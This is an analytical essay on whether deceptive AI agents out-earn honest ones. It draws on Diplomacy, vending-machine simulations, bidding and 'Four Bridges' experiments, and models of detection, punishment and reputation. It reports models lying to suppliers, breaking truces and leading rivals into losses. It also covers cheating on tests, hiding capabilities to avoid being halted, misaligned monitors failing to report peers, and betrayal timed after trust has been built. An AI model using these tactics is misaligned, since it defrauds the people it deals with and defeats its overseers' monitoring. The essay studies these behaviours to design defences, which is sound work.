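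A strict honesty constraint would allow the seller to say that a product passed a lenient test, as long as the client knows how lenient the test is. If the client thinks that only good products pass, and the seller relies on that mistake, the same statement becomes paltering (misleading someone with a true statement). Whether the rule allows a true statement therefore depends on whether the listener understands how the speaker chose what to show.

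Selective disclosure narrows the gap between honest and deceptive AI. A liar that the client believed completely would sell every time. That is 3.3 times as often as an honest seller that publishes a perfect test, but only 1.7 times as often as one that uses the lenient test. However, the lenient test gives the client little reason to come back, because a client that buys at exactly 50% confidence is no better off on average than if it had bought nothing.

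Choosing when to release information can work like leniency. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a model by the economist Ely in which something may go wrong at any moment and only the sender can see it. Suppose a client keeps paying for a service until it thinks there is a 20% chance that the service has failed. The supplier does best to say nothing while the client's doubts grow, and to start releasing information when they reach 20%. A strict honesty constraint would allow this silence, because the client knows it isn't evidence that the service is working and so isn't misled.

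AI models already have some skill at this kind of persuasion. Cheng and You asked models to move another AI's position on a controversial claim along a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 steps and GPT-4o gained 0.06. Over several rounds, when the model could adapt what it revealed, the gains were 1.27 and 0.62. Training also made a much smaller model significantly more persuasive. The listener was always an AI. Forty-five people judged that it mostly changed its mind in reasonable ways, but the experiment does not show how far a person would have moved.

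In real conversations, speakers rarely publish a rule for what they will leave out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI that wants to be clearly honest can tell the listener that it is arguing for one party and has left things out. It would still persuade people, though probably fewer than a rival that presents the same facts as the whole story.

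## How honest and deceptive AI agents fare against each other

A lie that changes one person's mind may do little for the liar over a year of business, and an honest agent may compensate by planning or bargaining better. Contests between AI agents for territory, money or votes capture more of these effects than single conversations do. But in most of these contests, the models differ in skill as well as honesty, so a liar's win doesn't show that lying helped.

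### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over Europe, starting in 1901. *AI Diplomacy*, which the media company Every launched in June 2025, has a language model play each power. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to own 18 wins. In each round, the models send up to five messages, private or public, and then submit secret orders that are revealed simultaneously. The game involves no luck, and an attack often needs an ally's support, so a power that believes a false promise can lose territory.

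Eighteen models took part, and Every reported that the most successful ones learned to lie and betray. In one game, OpenAI's o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looked close to winning. According to Every, o3 secretly protected Germany from elimination and then won at the last moment. Anthropic's Claude models kept cooperating even when they needed to deceive to survive.

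Betrayal in Diplomacy is easy to spot by comparing a player's promises with its later orders, although a player that breaks a promise may have changed its mind since making it. It is much harder to tell how much the betrayal helped. o3 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, so it might have beaten the Claude models without lying. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al.) also reports that results vary a lot from match to match, so a single dramatic win is weak evidence that lying helps.

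Meta's Cicero, an older system that reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, shows that skill can matter much more than talk. Meta had trained it to be honest, but *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work found it acting deceptively anyway. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), it still lied less than its human opponents and persuaded them less often, and one of the researchers called what it said "garbage". Yet it won 20 of 24 games. Its score hardly changed when the researchers restricted its messages or stopped it from sending any, so neither honesty nor deception can explain much of its success.

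### A year of running a vending machine

An agent that lies has more ways to profit in business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a vending machine over a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the difficulties.

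Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only in two cases. Either the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for models that ran a machine alone:

| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers |
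|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Astra, the only model in the table that didn't lie, earned the most. This doesn't show that honesty increased its earnings, because Astra is also much more expensive, at $810 in fees per run compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, and it might have earned even more by lying.

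Individual lies did sometimes work. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its old supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. If the machine sells the soda for $2.50, the profit on each one rises from $1.15 to $1.50, or by about 30%. The lie caused all of this gain only if the new supplier would have charged an honest buyer $1.35. The supplier might have accepted $1.00 from anyone who asked, and Andon Labs did not test this with an honest buyer.

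According to an unofficial summary by Claude World, the earlier Opus 4.6 got an even larger discount, 40%, after telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, although it also bought from others. It also saved hundreds of dollars by not paying refunds. Refusing a refund can be unfair without being deceptive, so not all of an unscrupulous model's extra profit comes from lying.

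Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and showed no instances of the deception seen in those models. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, an unrelated test, so it may have been less capable in some ways. A model can also lose money because it is easy to cheat, which is a different weakness from being unwilling to cheat others.

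In the newest result, from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the simulation, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score is therefore even harder to interpret than the earlier results, and is weak evidence of how much honesty hurts performance.

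### Rival machines on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Their instructions, quoted in notes titled *Andon Labs*, warn that only the most profitable agents will keep operating after the year ends. Each model knows that its rivals are AI systems, but they all use human pseudonyms, so it doesn't know which models they are.

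Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a round from July 2026. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, which lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, while Claude Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and later matched the price. Sol complained about this to the simulated management, which gave every report the same noncommittal answer and never intervened.

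An honest agent could join a price agreement and keep to it, though the agreement may be illegal. An agent is being deceptive when it promises a price it does not intend to charge. Models that did this more often did not clearly earn more. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

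Honest play has also won. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its Arena round by offering lower prices. Its rivals could have copied that strategy without breaking any honesty rule. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three lied to suppliers, so the result only compares deceptive agents of different ability.

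All models also still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year running a machine alone, four times what Astra made. With so much left to gain from better buying and pricing, small differences in business skill can easily hide the effect of lying.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself removes some of the differences between competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

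| Contest | Gain in success | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more deceptive even with instructions to stay truthful. So a developer who trains an AI only on its success can't rely on such instructions to keep it honest.

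The gains are small. Even if deception accounted for all of the increase in sales, f, the deceiver's gain relative to an honest unit's, would be only about 1.06. It probably didn't, because training can also teach a model to write clearer and livelier advertisements. But the models already deceived people to some extent before training, so El and Zou compared more deception with less, and the gap between a deceiver and a fully honest seller could be wider. The social media result also suggests that extra lies can add little, since disinformation nearly tripled while the gain was only 7.5%.

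### Making the same model more or less honest

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating honesty, because they steer the same model in different directions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities and costs. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and a second GPT-4o, acting as auditor, checked their claims against the profiles.

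The bidders were six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first, when each made a single proposal, permission to deceive changed no model's win rate by more than four percentage points. This was partly because, even without permission, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of sessions.

The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions, guided towards honesty, towards deception or in neither direction. Agents often won after both honest and deceptive guidance. Gemini, for example, won every contract after honest guidance, and Kimi K2 won 90% after deceptive guidance. The results diverged when agents used their new strategies in nine unfamiliar scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 100% of the time with the deceptive strategy and 67% with the honest one, which would make f about 1.5.

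Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations because honest bidding depends on the details of the job. This is plausible, since "we have done this many times before" suits almost any contract, while an honest bidder has to find a real strength that the client needs. But about 40% of the "honest" agents' turns still contained deception, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents with neutral guidance. The experiment therefore mostly compares two styles of lying, and the client had no way to check either.

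Casey and colleagues used a much stronger intervention in their game, Four Bridges. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and in the basic version the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents have 35 seconds to talk and then 35 seconds to choose.

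Three AI judges labelled each message, and fixed rules combined the labels with the facts of the game. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception if the informed agent does nothing to help the others. This definition is broader than what an honesty constraint forbids, but many models did worse than stay silent. Claude Opus 5, for example, proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

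Among eight frontier models, the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and it made little difference whether the agent was honest or deceptive. The discouraging reason is that at least one other agent usually entered the death room even after a clear warning, often after questioning it, which left more food for the rest.

The result changed when Casey and colleagues altered a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, and had it play against three copies of Gemma 4. The unaltered Qwen deceived in 86% of runs and got its own food room in 80%. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, it never deceived and got its own room in only 27% of runs. A version trained to be honest deceived in 6% of runs and got its own room in 37%.

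These figures allow a rough estimate of f. If Qwen shared with one other agent whenever it didn't get its own room, its average score is 1.8 in the original version and 1.27 or 1.37 in the honest ones, so f is about 1.4 or 1.3. If it sometimes shared with two or three others, f is higher.

Most of this loss comes from the rules of the game. If one agent enters the death room and the other three each have their own food, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1, a total of 5. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out as well as possible, the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, a total of 6. Honesty raises the group's total, but two agents then have to share food, and the agent that gave the warning may be one of them. Gemma could also respond faster than Qwen, which let it act on the warning before Qwen had claimed a room. Casey and colleagues found no sign in Qwen's play that the interventions had made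 it less capable, but they could not rule this out.

### What the rules do to a liar's return

These contests also differ in how easily a lie can come back to hurt the liar.

| Contest | Do the same parties meet again? | Can victims learn who lied? | Is there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Yes, until the game ends | Usually, from the revealed orders | Only what other players impose |
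| Vending-Bench, suppliers | Yes, if the model reorders | Rarely, since they can't see rival quotes | No fine, though a supplier could refuse a discount |
| Vending-Bench Arena, rivals | Yes, for a simulated year | Often, from prices, but only by pseudonym | Retaliation by rivals; management does nothing |
| Bidding for contracts | The bidder can learn from a past session | No, the client never sees the true profiles | No |
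| Four Bridges | No | No, in the basic version | No |

Repeated play makes lying less profitable if the victim can find out about it. Suppose a buyer saves $100 by citing a fake quote, but the supplier has a 30% chance of discovering the lie and would then stop selling to the buyer. If replacing the supplier would cost $400, the lie loses the buyer $20 on average. If the supplier can't discover the lie, repetition helps the buyer, because the same lie works on every order. Repetition also gives no protection in the last round, which may be why o3's late betrayal worked so well.

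Victims also need to know that there is something to ask about. When Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. The uninformed players also believed honest warnings far more often, and all of them avoided the death room in 228 of 229 honest runs. But some models switched to a different lie, and in 39 runs the informed player denied having the information when asked. Deception stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

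Liars in these contests faced no fine and kept their gains. Raising the harm to victims was no substitute for a penalty that falls on the liar. When Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5 became substantially more honest, and it still deceived in 76% of runs.

Real institutions mix these features. A city that buys software usually keeps the bids, sees whether the product works, and can sue the seller or exclude it from later contracts. The bidding experiment leaves all of this out, so its estimate of f is probably too high for public procurement. A wholesaler, by contrast, may never see the invoice behind a customer's claim about a rival's price, much as in Vending-Bench. Voters often have to choose before anyone can check a claim, and they can't take their votes back. Deception should give the largest advantage in contests like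 elections, particularly if the winner gains power over the people who would punish the deception.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates what an honest agent loses over a long contest with a deceptive one. Measuring that would require two versions of the same model, one free to deceive and one that reliably doesn't. Instructions alone won't produce this difference, because agents in a resource game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) deceived one another even without permission. Permission mainly added bluffing and diversion. Researchers would need something like the interventions on Qwen, so they would need a model whose weights they can change.

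Researchers would also need to check that honesty training hadn't damaged the model's business skills. The versions with and without honesty training could first run a shop with fixed prices, where lying is useless, and should earn about the same. A third version, with a similar amount of training on something unrelated to honesty, would show the effect of retraining by itself.

Mistakes could still be counted as lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates the two by asking the model a neutral question before each conversation to confirm that it knows the truth. The same procedure could catch an "honest" version that still lies, as Ying and colleagues' agents did. Auditors should also look for paltering (misleading with true statements), since the honest version might use it in place of lies.

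Ten agents could then share a market for a simulated year, nine of them honest and one deceptive, with the roles rotating between games. If all ten are equally skilled and honesty makes no difference, the deceiver gets 10% of the money on average. If it gets 14%, f is about 1.5. Running the market again with five deceivers would show whether deception becomes less profitable as it becomes more common.

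The researchers should vary three features independently: whether the agents meet again, whether victims can identify a liar, and whether liars are fined. Two settings for each feature would give eight versions of the market. In some games, the researchers could also tell customers which agents are honest, to measure how much agents earn from honesty that customers can check.

Such an experiment needs far more runs than the four Arena games that Andon Labs reported in September. If an agent's final balance typically varies by a fifth from one run to the next, detecting a 10% difference takes about 60 runs of each version. A solo run with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so 120 runs would cost about $12,500, and all eight versions of the market about $100,000. Markets with ten agents would cost more, though a small open-weight model could be much cheaper.

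## Exposing and punishing deception instead of copying it

An honest majority doesn't need to match a deceiver's gains if it can take them away. As Christiano pointed out, a large coalition can stop a harmful minority, and 99 units of resources should easily overpower one. But the majority first has to know that the minority is doing something harmful, and deception works by hiding this.

To punish the misaligned AI that won a city contract by inventing a customer, somebody has to notice the lie and prove it to the city. The city and the other bidders then have to agree on a response and carry it out before the money is gone. An honest AI can help at every stage, though it is better at finding evidence than at getting people to act on it.

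### Noticing the lie

Lies are often easier to find when people compare what they heard. If a deceiver promises all of one contract to each of twenty firms, each offer looks plausible to the firm that receives it. If the firms' AI systems compared the offers, they would find the problem in seconds. Firms that want to keep their offers confidential could send them to a shared auditor, which would report only that the promises add up to twenty times the contract.

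An honest AI can't set traps like the fake server, but it can inspect at random. Suppose it announces that it will check one delivery in ten and declines to say which. This misleads nobody about the rule, but a supplier that cheats on every delivery has a 65% chance of failing an inspection within ten deliveries, compared with 10% for a supplier that needs to cheat only once. Random checks therefore work much better against habitual cheats than against an AI that waits to cheat until a single important occasion.

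Detecting misbehaviour by AI systems is currently unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one set of tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model's own account of an incident may therefore be false, so investigators need records that the model cannot alter.

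AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI had anticipated.

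### Proving it and agreeing on a response

When deceivers are rare, most of a monitor's warnings can be wrong. Suppose 10 suppliers out of 1,000 are deceivers, and a monitor flags half of the deceivers and 1% of the honest suppliers. It flags five deceivers and about ten honest suppliers, so about two thirds of the flagged suppliers are honest. A second, independent check with the same error rates would clear almost all of those honest suppliers, but it would also miss half of the five deceivers. If the majority requires both checks before punishing a supplier, the share of deceivers it can punish falls from 50% to 25%.

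Accusations can also be lies. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. A misaligned AI could similarly send investigators many false complaints about its honest competitors. An honest AI should therefore give investigators evidence that they can check without trusting it, such as the original documents and the steps from them to its conclusion. If others can confirm that it doesn't make false accusations, its warnings may also get attention before the investigation is over.

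Even with proof, each member of the majority would prefer that someone else respond. Suppose deception raises the misaligned unit's share from 1% to 9.2%, as it did in the example where f was 10. The 99 honest units together lose 8.2 percentage points, but each loses only about 0.08. If stopping the deceiver requires giving up one percentage point, no honest unit gains by doing it alone, but all of them gain if they split the loss.

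They could agree on a response in advance, for instance that every member will stop trading with a supplier once a named auditor confirms a serious lie. Honest AI systems can help by reporting who has kept to the agreement. The deceiver has an incentive to undermine it, and may tell each member that the others have secretly backed out. The agreement will be much harder to break up if members can check such claims for themselves.

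Removing the deceiver's gains is usually the hardest part. A correction can reverse a false belief within minutes, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, but it does not return the money or authority that the deceiver gained through that belief. The city can cancel a contract, but it will find it harder to recover payments that the AI has already spent on computers, or to undo appointments that the AI made while it had authority. Honest AI can trace the money and list the decisions that people need to review, but somebody with the power to reverse those decisions still has to act.

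### How often monitors have to catch a deceiver

Mohseni gives a condition for when punishment is enough to keep misaligned AI from spreading. The model contains many AI variants, and each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. For each unit of resources, the aligned variant keeps 1 − x and the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread if and only if

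σq < x

Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to humans, and monitors confiscate everything from any misaligned variant they catch. Monitors must then catch at least 20% of misaligned variants to cancel their advantage. If monitors catch only 10%, misaligned variants keep an average of 90% of their resources while aligned ones keep 80%, so the misaligned ones spread. If monitors catch 30%, misaligned variants keep an average of 70% and die out. If the penalty takes only half of a variant's resources, monitors must catch at least 40%, and if it takes only 15%, even catching every misaligned variant isn't enough.

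Mohseni counts any loss that falls on a misaligned variant as a penalty, including fines, lost customers, and a developer's decision to retire it.

This model is about how much AI systems leave to humans. Mohseni does not apply it to honesty, so using it to study the cost of honesty is an extension. The connection is that an honest AI also gives something up, namely whatever it could have gained by lying. If a deceiver takes f times as much as an honest unit, it keeps f(1 − σq) after penalties. To stop it from getting ahead, the majority needs

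σq ≥ 1 − 1/f

The table applies this to some of the rough estimates of f from earlier experiments.

| Contest | f | Detection needed if the penalty takes everything | Detection needed if it takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver promotes a false theory, honest AI argues against it | 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Max bids for contracts | 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Both sides promote the same false theory | 2.6 | 62% | Impossible |

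So the majority can get by with quite poor detection where honest AI can make a good case, but not where lying is worth much more than telling the truth. In the supplier example, insisting on two checks left a detection rate of 25%. With full confiscation, that rate is enough when f is 1.1 but not when it is 1.5.

"Everything" here includes what the deceiver would have earned honestly. A penalty that takes back only the proceeds of the lie doesn't deter lying unless detection is certain. If f is 1.5 and monitors catch a deceiver a third of the time but take back only the extra 0.5, the deceiver still averages 1.33, compared with 1 for an honest unit. Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence because they reduce what honest units keep. If monitors mistakenly confiscate everything from 5% of honest units, the detection rate needed at an f of 1.5 rises from 33% to about 37%.

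The extension is also rough because it assumes a long series of contests in which gains and penalties affect how fast each side grows. A misaligned AI that plans one decisive lie has little reason to care about its average return.

### When the monitors are AI systems too

Developers and companies need to check far more AI activity than people can read, and Taylor and colleagues say it is common for one language model to monitor another. Mohseni considers monitors drawn from the same population as the systems they watch. A misaligned monitor doesn't report misaligned variants, so the detection rate falls from q₀ when every monitor is aligned to q₀(1 − z) when a share z of the population is misaligned.

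This creates a tipping point at

z = 1 − x / (σq₀)

Suppose again that aligned variants leave 20% to humans and the penalty takes everything, and that a fully aligned set of monitors would catch half of all misaligned variants. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of 60%. If half the population is misaligned, monitors catch 25% of misaligned variants, which is more than 20%, so the misaligned share shrinks. If 70% is misaligned, they catch only 15%, and misaligned variants take over.

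The tipping point falls when detection gets worse. If better hiding cuts q₀ from 50% to 25%, the tipping point drops from 60% to 20%. A population that is 30% misaligned would have recovered at the old detection rate but will now become entirely misaligned, even though its members' aims have not changed. If q₀ falls below 20%, there is no tipping point, and even a single misaligned variant can spread.

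Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AI becomes more capable. One of the paper's simulations assumes, for illustration, that a full set of reliable monitors would catch about 82% of misaligned variants at the starting level of capability, 45% at ten times that level and 8% at a hundred times. A variant that is caught loses half its resources, so its expected loss drops from 41% to about 4% over that range.

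The formula also assumes that the misaligned share of monitors grows gradually. In practice, a company might run a thousand copies of one model as monitors. If that model is misaligned, the share jumps from zero to 100% when the company installs them.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. These can be people or ordinary security logs. Another developer's model may also help, though less if its training gave it similar faults. Outside monitors can be worth using even if they catch less at first. In the example, outside monitors that always catch 25% are enough however many AI systems are misaligned, whereas inside monitors that initially catch 50% become useless after the tipping point.

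### When punishment doesn't deter

Mohseni's condition assumes that someone will impose the penalty. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when people would find that worthwhile. In Thompson's basic model, a misaligned AI wants zinc that humans own and can either buy or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI.

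Suppose the AI gains 3 by buying the zinc, gains 5 by stealing it unpunished, and loses 10 if the humans punish it. The humans would lose 8 from the theft. If they would lose 3 by punishing the AI, they will do it. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc, even though it cares nothing for human welfare. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they are better off accepting the theft, and the AI steals the zinc because it can foresee that too.

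Thompson extends the argument to resources that an AI could get by force, fraud or blackmail. The argument fits fraud less well, because the humans in the model always know about the theft before they decide what to do. If they discover it only some of the time, the AI in the example will trade only if the chance of discovery and punishment is above about 13%. This threshold is low, but it rises to a third if the AI loses only 1 from the punishment instead of 10.

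Small frauds are the obvious case in which enforcement isn't worthwhile. An AI might overcharge 10,000 customers by $8 each. If an investigation costs $5,000, no customer will pay for one, although together they have lost $80,000. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. Honest AI could make enforcement worthwhile by collecting the complaints and examining the accounts for far less than $5,000. Cheap investigation can deter fraud even if it is rarely needed, because it makes the threat of investigation believable.

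Penalties can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In another of Mohseni's models, humans halt any AI that they know to be highly capable, but an AI can try to hide its abilities at a small loss to itself. Suppose a misaligned AI gains 10 from continuing to run and loses 1 by hiding, and evaluators see through half of all attempts. It gains nothing by revealing its abilities and 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average by hiding them. Mohseni shows that aligned AI systems would also hide their abilities if they value continuing to run, so concealment is not evidence of misalignment.

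The AI has little to lose by hiding in this model, because humans who catch it treat it no worse than if it had been open from the start. Adding a penalty of 10 for concealment would turn its average gain of 4 into an average loss of 1. A rule that halts every capable AI also does the most harm to systems under an honesty constraint, since they cannot hide. Both problems suggest punishing AI systems for deceiving people, and not merely for being powerful.

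None of this works on an AI strong enough to evade or reverse any punishment. Thompson argues that such an AI may still hold back if people can move their business to a rival, because taking too much now would leave it with less to take later. Deception weakens this protection as well, because people may not leave if the AI can hide that it is stealing from them.

### Whether people would act in time

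In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that even powerful good AI could protect the world from bad AI. People may not trust the good systems enough to let them act. Responsible organisations would be reluctant to use AI aggressively, and global coordination seems unlikely to solve the problem. Byrnes also expects quarrels, laws and customs to slow humans down, which is one of his reasons for rejecting the strategy-stealing assumption.

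This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on the majority's strength. A coalition with 99% of all resources can still lose if it spends the decisive month arguing about whether the evidence is genuine, and a deceiver can prolong that argument without winning it.

But Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that could cause a sudden catastrophe, where one late response might be fatal. An AI that gains influence through contracts and investments usually needs longer, and courts, auditors and regulators deal with dishonest companies all the time without any global agreement. Law can also help divided people act, because if they have already accepted a standard of proof and a judge, they don't need to negotiate a new response to every lie. Abandoning these procedures for speed would help a deceiver that is good at making false accusations.

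Temporary measures could save time without requiring full proof. Of the 15 suppliers that the monitor flagged, five were deceivers, so confiscating everything the flagged suppliers own would ruin ten honest businesses. If the city instead freezes a flagged supplier's payments for a month while it investigates, this costs an honest supplier 2 but prevents a deceiver from doing 50 worth of damage. The freeze is worthwhile if the chance that the supplier is a deceiver is above about 4%, and here it is 33%. The city can then wait for the second check before it confiscates anything. However, it must be able to stop the payments itself, which it can't do if the AI it suspects is running the payment system.

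## When the advantage stays bounded and when it lasts

Some gains won by lying, such as control of a city's payment system, can last after the lie is discovered. How much influence a deceiver ends up with therefore depends less on the size of its first gain than on whether it gains once, keeps growing faster than everyone else, or reaches a position that nobody can take away.

### One gain, faster growth or permanent control

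Suppose a misaligned AI holds one of the world's 100 units of resources and doubles its holdings through a single fraud, as in the one-period 99-to-1 example. It then has 2 of 101 units, or about 2%. If it competes on equal terms from then on, it still has about 2% a century later.

A deceiver that can keep lying may do much better, even if each lie gains it less. Suppose deception makes its resources grow 5% faster each year than those of honest units. After t years its share is

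1.05ᵗ / (99 + 1.05ᵗ)

The table shows this for three invented growth advantages, each starting from 1%.

| Yearly growth advantage (illustrative) | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 10% | 57% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 54% | 99% |

For the first 14 years, the AI with the 5% advantage holds less than the one that doubled its holding through a single fraud. If the 5% advantage had applied only once, the AI that had it would have ended with 1.05%. The experiments' estimates of f, mostly between 1.1 and 2.6, could therefore mean a tiny loss for the majority or a ruinous one, depending on whether a deceiver can repeat its gain and reinvest it. The experiments don't establish whether it can, because most of them covered one conversation or one game.

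A deceiver's advantage may not hold steady at 5% for a century, because the deceiver runs out of people it hasn't already cheated and attracts more auditors as it grows. In the quiz experiment, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell with every question. But how far the advantage grows depends on how many times the deceiver reinvests its gains, and an AI that reinvests monthly gets through 100 rounds in about eight years.

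Mohseni's simulation of weakening monitors also covers growth of this kind. Fully misaligned variants start as 1% of the population, and nearly aligned ones as 80%. If the mix of variants never changes, the average human payoff falls below its baseline at time 0.75 on the simulation's scale. If successful variants spread, it falls below the baseline earlier, at 0.68 when they spread slowly, 0.49 at a medium speed and 0.29 when they spread fast. The speeds are assumptions, but the simulation shows how a small misaligned share can matter more when success quickly leads to growth.

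An AI can have permanent control without its influence growing. For example, it might talk a government into making it the only system that can issue commands to the power grid, and then hold that position for good. Even if its share of all influence stayed at 5%, the advantage would last, because people could no longer reverse it when they learned how the AI got it.

### Sobel's hostile adviser

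A deceiver that wants a large gain has a reason to be honest first. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show that an adviser is reliable, so advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Summarising the model in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) describe a good adviser who always tells the truth and a bad one whose goals are very different from the client's. The bad adviser first builds a reputation as a friend, then times its lie to gain as much as possible.

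Suppose an adviser has a 12-month contract and earns 1 for each month of sound advice. It can lie once and gain 6 instead of that month's fee, but the client will find out and dismiss it. If it lies in the first month, it gets 6. If it waits until the last month, it gets 11 + 6 = 17, so it gives sound advice for eleven months first. But suppose the client asks about a merger in the fifth month, and lying about it would gain the adviser 30. The adviser will lie then, for a total of 4 + 30 = 34. An honest adviser would earn 12 in either case. The deceiver's advantage therefore depends mostly on the largest decision the client trusts it with.

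The client does benefit from the good behaviour in the meantime. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) bases a political example on a model by Kreps and Wilson. In it, a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more able candidate is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The board sees a one in three chance that the able candidate shares its aims.

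For a single term, the board would hire the safe candidate, because the able one is worth only a third on average. Over five terms, it hires the able candidate for the first four. Even a hostile candidate follows the board's policy for three terms, has a 50% chance of defecting in the fourth, and defects in the fifth if rehired. By waiting, the hostile candidate gets a total of 10 on average, compared with 7 for defecting immediately.

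On these figures, the board gets about 3.9 from employing a hostile candidate and only 2.5 from hiring the safe one every time. Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board is better off not knowing who it has hired. But this depends on the board never losing more than one term's work to a betrayal. If the fifth term came with control of the pension fund, the board could lose far more than it had gained.

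Sobel's client needs only one lie to identify an enemy, because good advisers in the model never say anything false. Real AI systems make honest mistakes, so a single false statement proves much less. Mathevet and colleagues study a model closer to this situation. In one of their examples, a health agency reports whether the risk of infection is high, and it wants the public to take precautions whatever the risk. The public learns the true risk after each report. Some agencies are fairly trustworthy but occasionally exaggerate, while others choose strategically when to exaggerate.

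When a strategic agency has a very good reputation, it exaggerates every time and the public still believes it. Mathevet and colleagues call this "cashing in". At lower reputations it mixes true and false reports, and it can rebuild its reputation. For example, suppose that when the risk is low, a trustworthy agency exaggerates 20% of the time and a strategic one always does. If the public is 95% sure the agency is trustworthy, one false alarm lowers this to 79%. If a strategic agency would then tell the truth half the time, four truthful reports of low risk raise it to 96%.

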